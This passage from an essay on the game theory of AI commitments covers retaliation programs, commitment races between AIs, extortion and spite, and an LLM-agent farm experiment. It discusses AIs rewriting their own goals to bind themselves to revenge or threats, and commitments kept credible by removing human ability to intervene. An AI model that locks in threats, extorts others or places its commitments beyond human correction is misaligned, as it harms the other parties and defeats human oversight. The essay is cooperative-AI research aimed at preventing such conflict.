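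The shared draw is useful when players need to take turns but meet only once. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which two players who fight get 2 each. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if neither fights, both get nothing. If a joint coin flip decides who fights, each player gets 5 on average. Tennenholtz had proved a similar theorem, but only for programs that randomise separately, and two such programs can get at most 3⅛ each in this game. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* reports that programs that work by running each other also can't reach all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of randomness. Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) allows more general programs than Tennenholtz did and reduces the players' payoffs according to how long the programs run.

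### Deterring the raid without a taste for revenge

A's owner, who cares only about goods, can now submit a program like this:

1. Run B's program, with this program as its input.
2. If B's program raids, retaliate.
3. Otherwise, do nothing.

B's owner might submit a program that never raids, or one that always does. A third possibility is a cautious raider, which first works out how A's program would treat a constant raider. It stays at home if A's program would retaliate, and raids if it would not. The programs produce these payoffs, with A's first:

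| | B never raids | B always raids | B is a cautious raider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's program never retaliates | 10, 0 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| A's program retaliates against raiders | 10, 0 | 3, −2 | 10, 0 |

Against the cautious raider, A's owner does better with the retaliating program, which keeps 10 instead of 6. Against the retaliating program, B's owner gets 0 with the cautious raider and would get −2 with a constant raider. Neither owner gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. A keeps all 10 of its goods, as it did when it had a visible taste for revenge worth 5, but here the payoffs include no satisfaction from revenge.

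The second line of the program could be called revenge, since it instructs A to accept a loss of 3 to hurt B after the damage is done. Conditional programs keep the threat but remove the motive that made it believable. After a raid, the program's owner would still prefer it to yield, so the program deters B only if B expects that nobody will stop or rewrite it before it responds. Conditional programs therefore need something to prevent such interference. The theorem doesn't supply this, because it covers program games, in which players can't change their programs after submitting them.

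Removing the motive still has practical advantages. A taste for revenge worth more than 7 would make A welcome a raid, which a line of code can't do. The program's author can also limit the punishment to what deterrence requires. B won't raid as long as the chance of retaliation is above two thirds, so the program could retaliate with 70% probability, and B would then expect to lose 0.2 by raiding. If B raided anyway, A would keep 3.9 on average, compared with 3 for a vindictive A that retaliates every time. And an agent that runs this program has no lasting wish to harm B that might affect how it acts in other situations.

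These advantages depend on someone writing the right program, which is harder in more complex situations. Critch and colleagues add a third move to the Prisoner's Dilemma, encroachment, which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. They would like a program that secures mutual cooperation where it can, falls back on mutual defection where it can't, and encroaches only as a last resort. In 2022 they could describe such a program only loosely and listed it as an open problem. A vindictive agent needs no such list of responses. The two approaches may also be more alike than they appear in the raid, since an agent's preferences could depend on what type of opponent it faces.

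### Too many equilibria

A more serious difficulty is that the folk theorem supports bad outcomes as readily as good ones. In another equilibrium of the game in the table, B always raids and A never retaliates. B gets 4, the most it can get, and A gets 6, but would get only 3 if its program retaliated. The theorem allows this because 6 is A's minmax value.

It also allows outcomes that waste much of what the two sides have. Suppose both sides commit to a mixture in which B stays at home a third of the time, raids without resistance two ninths of the time, and raids and suffers retaliation the remaining four ninths. A then averages 6 and B averages 0, which are their minmax values. Both would do better by alternating at random between peace and unresisted raids, which would give A 8 and B 2. But neither can gain by abandoning the arrangement alone, because the other's fallback move would hold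 it to what it already gets. So even agents with perfect commitment devices and no taste for revenge can be stuck in an equilibrium where nearly half of their encounters end in retaliation.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that having so many equilibria makes coordination hard. They compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. The two are unlikely to do so by chance, but quite likely to if they can talk first. Kalai and colleagues also suggest giving players fewer devices to choose from, so that only efficient or fair outcomes are possible. That would require someone with the authority to limit the choice.

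In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, populations moved to cooperation even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium, which gives some reason for optimism. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the raid, peace and an unresisted raid both leave a total of 10, and A and B disagree about who should have it. Success in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore poor evidence about whether the agents would reach peace or an unresisted raid.

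Vindictiveness doesn't solve this problem either. An agent could just as well want to punish anyone who refuses to pay it tribute, and others might pay if they could see this.

The outcome may depend instead on what A's owner believes about B's program. In the table, the cautious raider does at least as well for B as the other two programs, whichever program A's owner submits. But if A's owner expects to face it, they will submit a program that retaliates against raiders, and B will get 0. If A's owner is convinced that B's program always raids, regardless of A's code, the best reply is never to retaliate, and B gets 4. B's owner therefore has a reason to choose a program that ignores A's code, as long as A's owner learns of the choice before settling on a program. The theorem leaves this out because it assumes that both players commit at the same time.

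## The case that the power to install such dispositions starts a dangerous race

A's owner has as much reason as B's to settle on a program early and let the other side find out. If both act early and neither knows what the other has done, B raids, A retaliates, and they end with 3 and −2, the worst result in the game for each of them. In a commitment race like this one, each side hurries to bind itself first so that the other must adapt. An agent that can edit its own goals could enter such a race at any moment, and it could bind itself by adopting a vindictive disposition.

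### Why being first pays

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) described the danger for "consequentialists", agents that choose actions purely by their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about, so it treats a malicious threat like any other obstacle. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten others when they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and they give in to believable threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. Even a consequentialist child would refuse to hand over his lunch money if paying once meant paying every day. The argument is therefore about encounters where the stakes are too high, or reputation matters too little, for refusing to be worthwhile.

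In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Both drivers therefore have a reason to do it early, where "early" depends on what an agent knows rather than on the date. A consequentialist adapts to every commitment it knows about when it decides, so to avoid adapting to the other side's commitment, it has to make its own before learning of it. That may mean committing before it has thought much about the other side or about bargaining. If both agents do this, they can't check whether their commitments are compatible, and neither can back down if they turn out to conflict.

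Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand for more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both standard mathematical definitions of a reasonable division. Nash's maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose AIs X and Y are dividing 100 units of computing power. X can use all of it, but Y has no use for more than 50. The product of their gains is largest when each gets 50. But X could have gained 100 and Y only 50, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives X twice as much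 as Y, or about 67 and 33. If X follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and Y follows Nash, X asks for 67 and Y asks for 50. Each asks only for what it considers fair but sees the other as a bully. This happens even when neither misreads what the other did, and misreading would cause further errors.

Kokotajlo argues that agents as a group benefit from learning more before they commit, but that each one gains by committing sooner than the others. Even advanced AIs that foresee this danger may therefore bind themselves while they are less wise than they will later become.

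Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but they may not be as rare among AIs. Kokotajlo points out that people can't acquire a lifelong desire for revenge at will. The fictional avenger Inigo Montoya acquired his only after his father was murdered, whereas an AI might only need to change its code. AIs may also find it easier to make threats credible, be harder to retaliate against, and care less about their reputations. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have bound herself to carry out the threat.

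These replies assume that an AI can set its goals precisely, which developers can't yet do reliably. Kokotajlo claims that the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing disastrous commitments, not that such commitments are the default outcome.

### Why the same disposition serves extortion

A disposition to punish anyone who refuses to pay tribute works in the same way as one to punish raiders. Suppose that B now holds the goods worth 10, A holds nothing, and A demands 4. If B refuses, A can let the matter drop or attack, and an attack again reduces A's payoff by 3 and B's by 6. The two situations compare as follows, with A's payoff first:

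| | A punishes taking | A punishes refusal |
|---|---|---|
| B does what A wants | 10, 0 | 4, 6 |
| B doesn't, and A lets it pass | 6, 4 | 0, 10 |
| B doesn't, and A attacks | 3, −2 | −3, 4 |

Each entry in the right-hand column is the one beside it with 6 moved from A to B. Adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change what that player should do, so the two columns are the same game in game theory. The thresholds from the raid, for how strongly A must want revenge and how likely B must think this is, therefore apply unchanged there.

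"I retaliate if you take" and "I retaliate if you refuse" therefore have the same structure. They differ in who had the better claim to the goods beforehand, which isn't part of the payoffs. Most people care about that difference, but a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense does not. If A should install the first disposition because it raises A's payoff from 6 to 10, then A should also install the second when B holds the goods, because it raises A's payoff from 0 to 4.

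Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined people who could not deceive one another and always did what was best for themselves. One of them could gain by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out threats, and could then force others to work as slaves. Parfit's remedy was to become a "threat-ignorer", who ignores all threats even at great personal cost. A threat-fulfiller would have no reason to threaten someone who was visibly a threat-ignorer.

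In Parfit's example, two people share a desert island, and one forces the other to work by threatening to blow them both up. The victim ends his slavery by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer. Then the bomber forgets about the change and demands a coconut, the victim refuses, and both die. The victim's remedy had also depended on his acting first. Parfit remarks that the bomber had foolishly failed to threaten in advance to ignore any such change, and could have kept his slave if he had done so. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach. The victim would soon be free if he gave up the coconut, but his disposition still leads him to refuse.

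AI agents could also use commitments for extortion in more ordinary settings. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of ransomware, which works better if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data after payment. It also warns that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand more decisions to AI agents. A race to make credible threats could therefore leave people unable to call those threats off.

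### Two demands for 60%

Agents can also clash because verifying each other's commitments takes time. DiGiovanni gives an example in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 research plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent conflict between powerful AIs. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. When one does this, the other needs time to verify it. Before it has, it may lock its own successor into demanding 60% too, so that the two demands total 120% of the resource.

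The danger depends on how long verification takes compared with the period over which the AIs act. Suppose two AIs each lock in a demand at a random moment within the same 30 days, unless one has already verified that the other has done so. If verification takes three days, they clash when their chosen moments are less than three days apart, and the probability of this is 1 − (27/30)², or 19%. If verification took one day, the probability would be about 7%. But if both AIs act within the first six days, a three-day delay makes a clash 75% likely. Faster verification therefore helps less if the AIs also act faster.

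Neither AI has to be reckless for this to happen. Suppose that a clash leaves both with nothing, and that two successors left free to negotiate would get 50% each. Let p be one AI's estimate of the probability that the other will lock in its demand blind. Locking in 60% then gives the first AI an average share of 60(1 − p)%, while leaving its successor free gives it at most 40p + 50(1 − p)%. Locking in gives the larger average share whenever p is below one fifth. Two AIs that each estimate the probability at 15% might therefore both lock in their demands and clash.

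An AI, X, could add an escape clause to its commitment, demanding 60% unless it verified that the other AI, Y, had made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni doubts that this would always solve the problem, because if Y knows that X will back down, Y can safely demand 60%, or even 90%. X may foresee this and leave the clause out. DiGiovanni's agenda instead focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were.

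### Whether anyone needs to hurry

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) faces no real time pressure. An agent has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, and before it has spent so much computation on its decision that the other side can no longer simulate it and read the result. Neither deadline is urgent, so the agent can think for as long as it likes about what to demand, provided it doesn't look at the other side's commitment.

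The post also proposes a way to limit the damage if two blind demands overlap. Suppose two sides are dividing a pie. Each commits to destroy whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand leaves, plus half a point for every point by which it ends up short of its own demand. If both demand 49%, nothing is destroyed. If both demand 51%, each takes 50%, loses one point under the first rule and two under the second, and ends with 47%. By the same rules, two demands for 60% would leave each side with 20%, so demands that exceed the pie by a fifth would destroy three fifths of it.

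The second rule requires a small, measured amount of revenge. The proposal needs this rule because a side could otherwise demand 70% at no risk. That side would get 70% from anyone who asked for only 30%, and would still get 49% from anyone who asked for 51%.

Within days, the post carried a notice of a potentially fatal flaw in its argument. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, under which it yields to anyone who locked in an extreme demand before learning of the exception. The exception avoids some fights and can't have encouraged demands made by agents who didn't know about it, so it seems to have no downside. But if agents reason this way, they benefit from locking in extreme demands without looking, and the race may return. The revised post still defends the two rules as a way to stop a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

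Having time to think also doesn't let an agent know what the other side will demand. For a pie that both sides value equally, 50% is an obvious guess. When X can use 100 units and Y only 50, there is no equally obvious division, and the two could still settle on different ones however long they think. The agents in the post are not rushed, as they are in Kokotajlo's argument, but they still don't know each other's demands, which is enough to cause the war between X and Y.

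An agent can also remove the advantage of rushing to lock in a demand by sometimes refusing such demands. Suppose an AI thinks an even split is fair and meets another that has locked in a demand for 60%, and a fight would leave both with nothing. If the first gives way with a probability just under five sixths and otherwise fights, the other gets slightly less than 50% on average, so an AI that expects this treatment does no better by demanding 60% than by asking for half. But the threat of refusal does not deter an AI that locked in its demand without expecting it, and then the two fight about one time in six. An AI that thinks 60% is its fair share could apply the same rule to anyone who insists on half.

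### Commitments that depend on each other

If their commitments can refer to one another, agents may not have to guess. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives the example of a plan for electing the US president by national popular vote. Each participating state commits its electoral votes to the winner of that vote if enough other states do the same, so no state takes a risk by signing first. Some commitment devices also require every party's consent before they take effect, which prevents one party from binding itself without the others' knowledge.

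*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or their models' source code, which may be impractical, and that different agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways.

Even agents that could overcome these obstacles might clash. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* considers two AIs, Alice and Bob, that can make fully credible conditional commitments. Bob could avoid a clash by reading Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own. But Alice has a reason to make her program demand more from anyone who looked first, because looking suggests that Bob is willing to adapt. Since looking will probably get him a worse deal, Bob might reasonably choose not to look, and risk conflict for the chance that Alice's program accepts his terms.

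Bob could instead choose his program without seeing Alice's and have it lower its demands if they turn out to be incompatible with hers. Alice has a reason to exploit that too, by demanding more from any program with such a clause. The two also can't count on reasoning the same way, because even if they accept the same theory of rational choice, they may model the situation differently or have different evidence about each other.

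DiGiovanni concludes from this only that the ability to make conditional commitments doesn't guarantee compatible demands, not that conflict is inevitable or rational. The argument doesn't depend on a literal race, because Bob's difficulty comes from what Alice can infer from his willingness to look, however much time they have.

### What the agents know and when they know it

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* treats timing and information as things the agents choose. It divides their dealings into two phases at time T, when each agent first knows which single program the other has committed to. Before T, an agent can commit to a program or to limits on the program it will use. It can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. It can also prepare, for example by thinking longer or developing new ways to make commitments credible.

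After T, each program outputs a demand and a fallback plan in case bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If not, each agent carries out its fallback plan, which may be to walk away or to fight. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept. Otherwise, it might demand at least half and fight if Bob refuses.

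T need not be a deadline imposed from outside, since it depends on when the agents choose their programs and verify each other's. This partly supports the view that nobody needs to hurry. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it credibly. Bob could use the delay to lock in a high demand, but he would want to only if he expected Alice to learn of it and adapt. If she closes her information channel, she can show him that his commitment won't influence her. But Bob might close his channel for the same reason, and then both choose without knowing what the other has chosen.

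The theorems about conditional programs describe equilibria, but DiGiovanni's model doesn't assume that agents reach one. To reach one reliably, Alice and Bob would each have to predict the other's program, but both have a reason to stay uncertain about it until they have committed.

The agents could try to predict each other from past behaviour, but their earlier dealings may have involved much lower stakes, and each has probably changed its beliefs about others since then. They could also imagine themselves in each other's place, but DiGiovanni expects this to work only among agents that reason in similar ways. The theorems therefore show that good outcomes are possible, but not that agents would find them.

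The model is simplified in several ways. All commitments are fully credible, and neither agent has private information, such as about its own strength. The developers' choices are left out. There are also only two agents, so neither has a reputation to protect among onlookers. Concern for reputation restrains Kokotajlo's consequentialists in everyday cases, so conflict may be less likely among agents that many others are watching.

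Those who fear a race assume that agents expect others to learn of their commitments in time and give way. If Alice knows that Bob won't look before he commits, committing early gives her no influence over his choice. Those who see no need to hurry must assume that agents will make compatible demands without seeing each other's commitments, which is much more plausible when they are dividing a pie they value equally than in the raid. Conditional commitments remove the need for lucky guesses only if each agent can read the other's program before its own demand becomes irrevocable, and only if the other doesn't demand more from it because it looked.

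## Whether everyone ends up worse off when all adopt

In that example, a visible desire for revenge let agent A keep 10 instead of 6, but only A had one. If A's developer benefits from installing such a motive, B's developer may well benefit from doing the same. So whether vindictive dispositions benefit agents also depends on how the agents fare once all of them have one.

### Two agents that can raid each other

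Suppose that A and B each hold goods worth 10, and each can raid the other for 4. A raid also breaks goods worth 0.5. Retaliating still costs the avenger 3 and the raider 6. Each developer chooses between a plain agent, which cares only about goods, and a retaliatory one, which also visibly wants revenge on anyone who raids it. Both kinds will raid an agent that won't strike back. The developer of the agent named on the left gets:

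| | Other agent is plain | Other agent is retaliatory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Retaliatory | 14 | 10 |

Two plain agents raid each other, so each gains 4 and loses 4.5. Two retaliatory agents leave each other alone. A retaliatory agent does better than a plain one against either kind of opponent, so both developers install the motive. With these payoffs, both end up slightly better off than if neither had installed it.

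That changes if retaliatory agents sometimes fight. When both attack, each loses 3 by attacking and 6 by being attacked. If this happens in a fraction f of their encounters, each averages 10 − 9f, which is less than 9.5 once f exceeds one eighteenth, or about 5.6%. But a developer who went back to a plain agent alone would get only 5.5, so no developer gains by switching first unless f is above 50%. When f is between 5.6% and 50%, the developers face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which installing the motive is defecting.

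Such fights could result from mistakes, from agents that punish the refusal of tribute as well as raids, or from agents that disagree about what counts as bullying, as Kokotajlo's two AIs did.

### Spite that needs no provocation

Many models of how preferences evolve have each agent put a fixed weight on the other's payoff, whatever the other has done. This is a cruder motive than revenge, and a negative weight amounts to unconditional spite. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton study such preferences in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. In their game, two agents each choose a number, which can stand for how hard they push. If they choose a_i and a_j, agent i receives a_i(k·a_j + m − a_i). When k is negative, each agent's pushing harms the other. Each agent tries to maximise its own payoff plus its weight w times the other's, and both agents know both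 weights.

If k = −1 and m = 12, the agents could be two firms that sell the same product, where a_i is firm i's output and each unit earns a profit of 12 minus the total output.

A selfish agent (w = 0) does best by choosing half of what the other leaves, (12 − a_j)/2. Two selfish agents therefore choose 4 each. Every unit earns 12 − 8 = 4, so each agent gets 16.

An agent with weight w also takes into account that each unit it adds lowers the other agent's payoff by a_j. Its best choice is (12 − (1 + w)a_j)/2, which is 6 − a_j/3 when w = −1/3. When a spiteful agent with this weight meets a selfish one, the spiteful agent chooses 4.8 and the selfish agent chooses 3.6. Each unit then earns 3.6, so the spiteful agent gets 17.28 and the selfish agent gets 12.96. If both are spiteful, they choose 4.5 each, each unit earns 3, and each agent gets 13.5.

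This is a Prisoner's Dilemma too. Spite raises an agent's payoff from 16 to 17.28 against a selfish opponent and from 12.96 to 13.5 against a spiteful one, yet two spiteful agents each get 2.5 less than two selfish ones. The spiteful agent gains because its opponent sees that it will choose a higher number and responds by choosing a lower one. If the opponent can't see the spite, or has committed itself to ignoring it, it still chooses 4. The spiteful agent then chooses about 4.67 and gets 15.56, less than the 16 it would have got by being selfish.

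The weight of −1/3 comes from a general formula, w = k/(2 − k), which DiGiovanni and colleagues credit to Possajennikov. If agent i pushes one unit harder, agent j, whose weight is w, changes its own choice by k(1 + w)/2. To maximise its material payoff, i should take this reaction into account. An agent with weight w instead ignores the reaction and counts the effect on j's payoff, multiplied by w. When the agents are alike, both calculations lead to the same choice if w equals the reaction, k(1 + w)/2. Solving for w gives k/(2 − k). An agent with this weight therefore does as well as any agent could against another of its kind, and a rare newcomer with a different weight does worse.

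It may seem odd that more spite isn't better still. An agent with w = −1 cares only about the gap between its own payoff and the other's, and it always chooses 6. The agent named on the left gets:

| | Against w = 0 | Against w = −1/3 | Against w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 (selfish) | 16 | 12.96 | 9 |
| w = −1/3 | 17.28 | 13.5 | 8 |
| w = −1 | 18 | 12 | 0 |

Extreme spite is the best response to a selfish opponent, but the result is disastrous if both agents adopt it. Against an extremely spiteful opponent, the best choice is to be selfish and get a payoff of 9. The choice between selfishness and mild spite is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but adding extreme spite makes the game more like Chicken. A developer who could visibly commit first would choose extreme spite (−1) and get 18.

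Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, proved that a population with any initial mixture of weights between −1 and 1 converges on k/(2 − k), provided k lies between −0.4 and 0.5 and isn't zero. Their proof doesn't cover k = −1. For that case, it is known that a population of mildly spiteful agents would persist against newcomers, but not that every population would reach that state.

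DiGiovanni and colleagues also found that the result weakens when some agents can commit to a fixed action regardless of whom they meet. Both a population that always plays the selfish equilibrium (4 in the example) and one with the weight k/(2 − k) can then persist, but neither reliably drives out every newcomer.

### When selection favours altruism instead

If k is positive, the same formula gives a positive weight, which is altruism. With k = 1/2 and m = 12, the stable weight is +1/3. Two selfish agents get 64 each, and two altruists get 67.5 each. When an altruist meets a selfish agent, the altruist gets 64.26, slightly more than the 64 it would get if it were selfish. The selfish agent gets 66.94, less than the 67.5 it would get if it were an altruist. Each developer therefore gains by installing altruism whatever the other does, and everyone is better off when all do.

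Whether everyone ends up worse off depends on how an agent responds when the other pushes harder. Actions are strategic substitutes if pushing then becomes less worthwhile, as in Chicken, and strategic complements if it becomes more worthwhile. Heifetz and colleagues derive a general rule for the direction in which selection moves preferences away from selfishness. Applied to altruism and spite, the rule implies that selection favors spite under substitutes, because visible spite makes the other back off, and altruism under complements, because visible goodwill leads the other to reciprocate.

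Whether the rule favours altruism does not depend on whether the actions harm or help the other agent, because that effect enters the rule twice and cancels out. For example, in an arms race where each side builds more when the other does, weapons harm the other side, but the rule still favours altruism because when one side holds back, the other does too.

*Evolutionary Stability, Cooperation, and Hamilton's Rule* reaches the same conclusion for large populations whose members meet at random. Evolution favours spite when the agents' actions are substitutes and altruism when they are complements. Selfishness is stable when neither agent's action affects how worthwhile the other's is, but such exact independence is rare. In a survey of the field, Alger and Weibull conclude that evolution undermines pure self-interest in virtually all games if individuals know each other's preferences.

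Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, point out that a small bias hardly lowers its holder's payoff directly, because it moves the holder only slightly away from the best choice, but its effect on the other agent's behaviour is usually not negligible. In the game with k = −1, a weight of −0.1 would lower an agent's payoff by 0.04 if its opponent did not react. Because the opponent backs off, the agent gains 0.48 instead.

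So the theory gives no general reason to expect spite, and AI agents will play many different games. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations facing a mixture of games with k = 0.5 and k = −0.5. They penalized agents for each separate rule they used, so one general preference could incur a smaller penalty than a fixed action for every game. When the penalty was high enough, the populations settled on a single weight for both games. An even mixture produced altruism. Compared with lower penalties, the high penalty gave the agents the highest combined payoff when up to 70% of the games had a negative k, but nearly the lowest when 90% did.

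*Comparative Statics of Altruism and Spite* shows more generally that, at stable equilibria, more altruism either raises a group's total material payoff or leaves it unchanged. A group of altruists can get a lower total than a selfish or spiteful group, but only at an unstable equilibrium. Universal, unconditional spite therefore never raises the group's total at a stable equilibrium, even where each member gains individually from being spiteful. The result doesn't cover revenge, which is a response to provocation.

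### Farms that refuse to trade with norm-breakers

The models so far reduce a disposition to one number. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) ran an experiment with AI agents that follow constitutions, which are short lists of principles in plain language. The agents can see one another's constitutions. The experiment tests whether agents that punish norm-breakers can maintain a norm while their constitutions change.

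Each run began with 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, and lasted 100 rounds. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made every decision. In each round, a farm chose a seed, met a farm with the other crop, and decided whether to trade. They could make beer only if both agreed. Each farm then decided how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Forty farms died each round, and the survivors won the vacant places with probabilities proportional to their investment. Each new farm inherited the winner's constitution, so giving beer to humans made a farm's constitution less likely to spread.

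Constitutions also changed between rounds. For each farm, the model had a 25% chance of rewriting one principle from scratch, using only what had happened to the farm in that round. Every farm then revised its whole constitution based on experience.

Chassang compared four starting constitutions, with ten runs of each:

- **Altruist.** Give at least 50% of the beer to humans.
- **Altruistic enforcer.** Do the same, and refuse to trade with farms that don't commit to giving at least 40%.
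- **Norm enforcer.** Also refuse farms that aren't selective about their own partners, including by a rule like this one.
- **Pragmatic norm enforcer.** Give 50% if the partner commits to sharing and 30% otherwise. Apply all the trading restrictions only if farms gave away more than 40% on average in the previous round. Below that, require only that a partner gives something.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Total beer produced | Successful trades |
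|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Giving declined under all four constitutions, so none preserved the norm. Under the first three, giving had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds. But enforcement slowed the decline, and the pragmatic enforcers gave a larger share throughout than either of the other two kinds of enforcer. The four constitutions ranked in the same order in runs with Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model.

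Strict enforcement also lowered output, with norm enforcers producing 23% less beer than altruists because they refused so many trades. Humans got hardly more from them than from the simpler enforcers. Even at the end of the runs, when the farms gave little to humans, they still refused a significant share of trades. Chassang takes this as a sign that the habit of refusing outlasts the norm it was meant to protect. This is worrying for anyone considering installing vindictive motives, since the punishment may continue after it has stopped serving its purpose.

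### Why strict enforcers collapsed

Chassang's theory explains why a rule about partners' own partners might help. Suppose every farm gives to humans and refuses to trade with farms that don't. A farm that stops checking its partners loses nothing, because nobody punishes it for that. Once enough farms have stopped checking, a farm can stop giving too. Adding a rule against farms that don't check leaves the same problem, since nobody checks whether farms enforce the new rule. A rule that refers to itself solves this, because a farm that drops any part of the rule breaks it. In a very large population, a few farms that broke such a rule could trade only with each other, and would die out.

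The protection fails once deviants are numerous. Suppose a share e of the population are norm enforcers, who give away half their beer, and the rest are selfish. Enforcers trade only with each other, so they invest e/2 on average. That leaves selfish farms to trade only with each other, so they invest 1 − e. The enforcers' share therefore grows only when e is above two thirds. If chance and mutation push it below that, their refusal to trade with selfish farms leaves them too few partners to keep up, and they shrink faster the rarer they become.

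Going from a selfish population back to one of enforcers is much harder, since a few enforcers would have to reach two thirds of the population by luck. According to Chassang's formula, a population of ten farms with very rare mutations would consist of enforcers only about 0.2% of the time, and larger populations even less often. This assumes that mutations in both directions are equally likely, which favors the enforcers, because there are more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it.

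In the theory, pragmatic enforcers avoid the trap by behaving like selfish farms while they are in a minority, trading with everyone and giving nothing away, so selfish farms have no advantage over them. They start to refuse others only once they have a majority, and start to give only once that majority is large enough to sustain it, which means at least two thirds if they give away half. If mutations are very rare, a population of pragmatic and selfish farms spends at least half its time entirely pragmatic. The experiment used a softer version, which still gave something in bad times. Chassang suggests that the advantage of these farms over strict enforcers came from being selective when it did less damage to their own growth. They weren't less selective overall, since they completed about as many trades.

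A strict enforcer resembles a vindictive agent in that it goes on punishing after punishment has stopped doing any good. But refusing to trade is a mild sanction. Both farms lose the beer they could have made that round, but neither destroys anything the other already has, and neither can start a feud that kills them both. The farms also don't anticipate punishment and change their behavior to avoid it, as B does in the raid. Bad principles disappear only if the farms that hold them fail to expand, so the experiment tests whether punishment can weed out norm-breakers, not whether it can deter them. The norm also benefits humans at the farms' expense, so it is harder to sustain than a norm against raiding, which would benefit the agents themselves.

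### What developers stand to gain

A developer who makes one agent mildly spiteful in the game with k = −1 gains 1.28 for its owner, while the other agent's owner, who had no say in the decision, loses 3.04. Heifetz and colleagues show in *What to maximize if you must* that such incentives are common. In almost every game they consider, a player can gain by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from the player's own, and selling such delegates could be profitable.

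Outsiders may gain or lose. If the agents are two competing firms, mutual spite raises their total output from 8 to 9 and lowers the profit on each unit from 4 to 3, which benefits customers. People caught up in a fight over territory or computing power would get no such benefit.

The incentive also depends on how often a developer's agents deal with each other. Alger and Weibull find that selection becomes more favourable to altruism when agents meet their own kind more often than they would by chance. Suppose a developer wants to maximise its agents' total earnings and everyone else's agents are selfish. Mild spite then raises that total only if less than about 34% of its agents' dealings are with one another, because each of those dealings yields 13.5 instead of 16. If everyone else's agents are already spiteful, the threshold is about 18%. A developer with a large market share would thus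 have reason to avoid spite, although each of its customers might still want a tougher agent than other customers have.

Developers can also produce spite without intending to. Macé and colleagues warn that selecting agents by rank instead of absolute score rewards them for harming competitors. In the externality game, an agent trained to maximise its lead over its opponent would have a weight of −1, and two such agents would earn nothing. They suggest selecting on absolute performance, removing some of the zero-sum games and games with strategic substitutes from training, and screening out human demonstrations that could teach spite. They add that developers would need to know that these changes don't make an AI much less competitive.

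The externality game gives some idea of what a developer might lose by removing spite from its agent when its rival does not. If both agents are mildly spiteful and one developer removes the spite, its own agent's payoff falls by only 0.54, from 13.5 to 12.96. But the rival's payoff rises by 3.78, which matters a great deal if customers choose the agent that wins. If both developers removed the spite, each agent's payoff would rise by 2.5.

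Two developers might achieve this if each publishes a specification of how its agent should behave and promises in it to leave out spite as long as the other does. If both keep the promise, each gets 16. A developer who broke it openly would soon face a spiteful opponent and get 13.5. One who broke it secretly would get 15.56 in a one-off encounter, because an opponent that expects a selfish agent doesn't back off. This restraint may therefore be easier to sustain than many arms agreements, since an agent has to display its spite to benefit from it. A developer might still try to show the spite to its agent's opponents while hiding it from everyone else.

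A published specification also helps only if the agent follows it. Chassang notes that Anthropic has published a good deal about the constitution of its model Claude, but that outsiders may find it hard to check whether the constitution guides every important decision. Proving that it does could require a company to reveal internal information and trade secrets. Chassang instead proposes that agents base their treatment of others on the choices they observe. A developer could then promise restraint towards agents that behave with restraint, and refuse to deal with the others only once most of the market has made the same promise.

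## Whether a blunt disposition can do what a conditional program does

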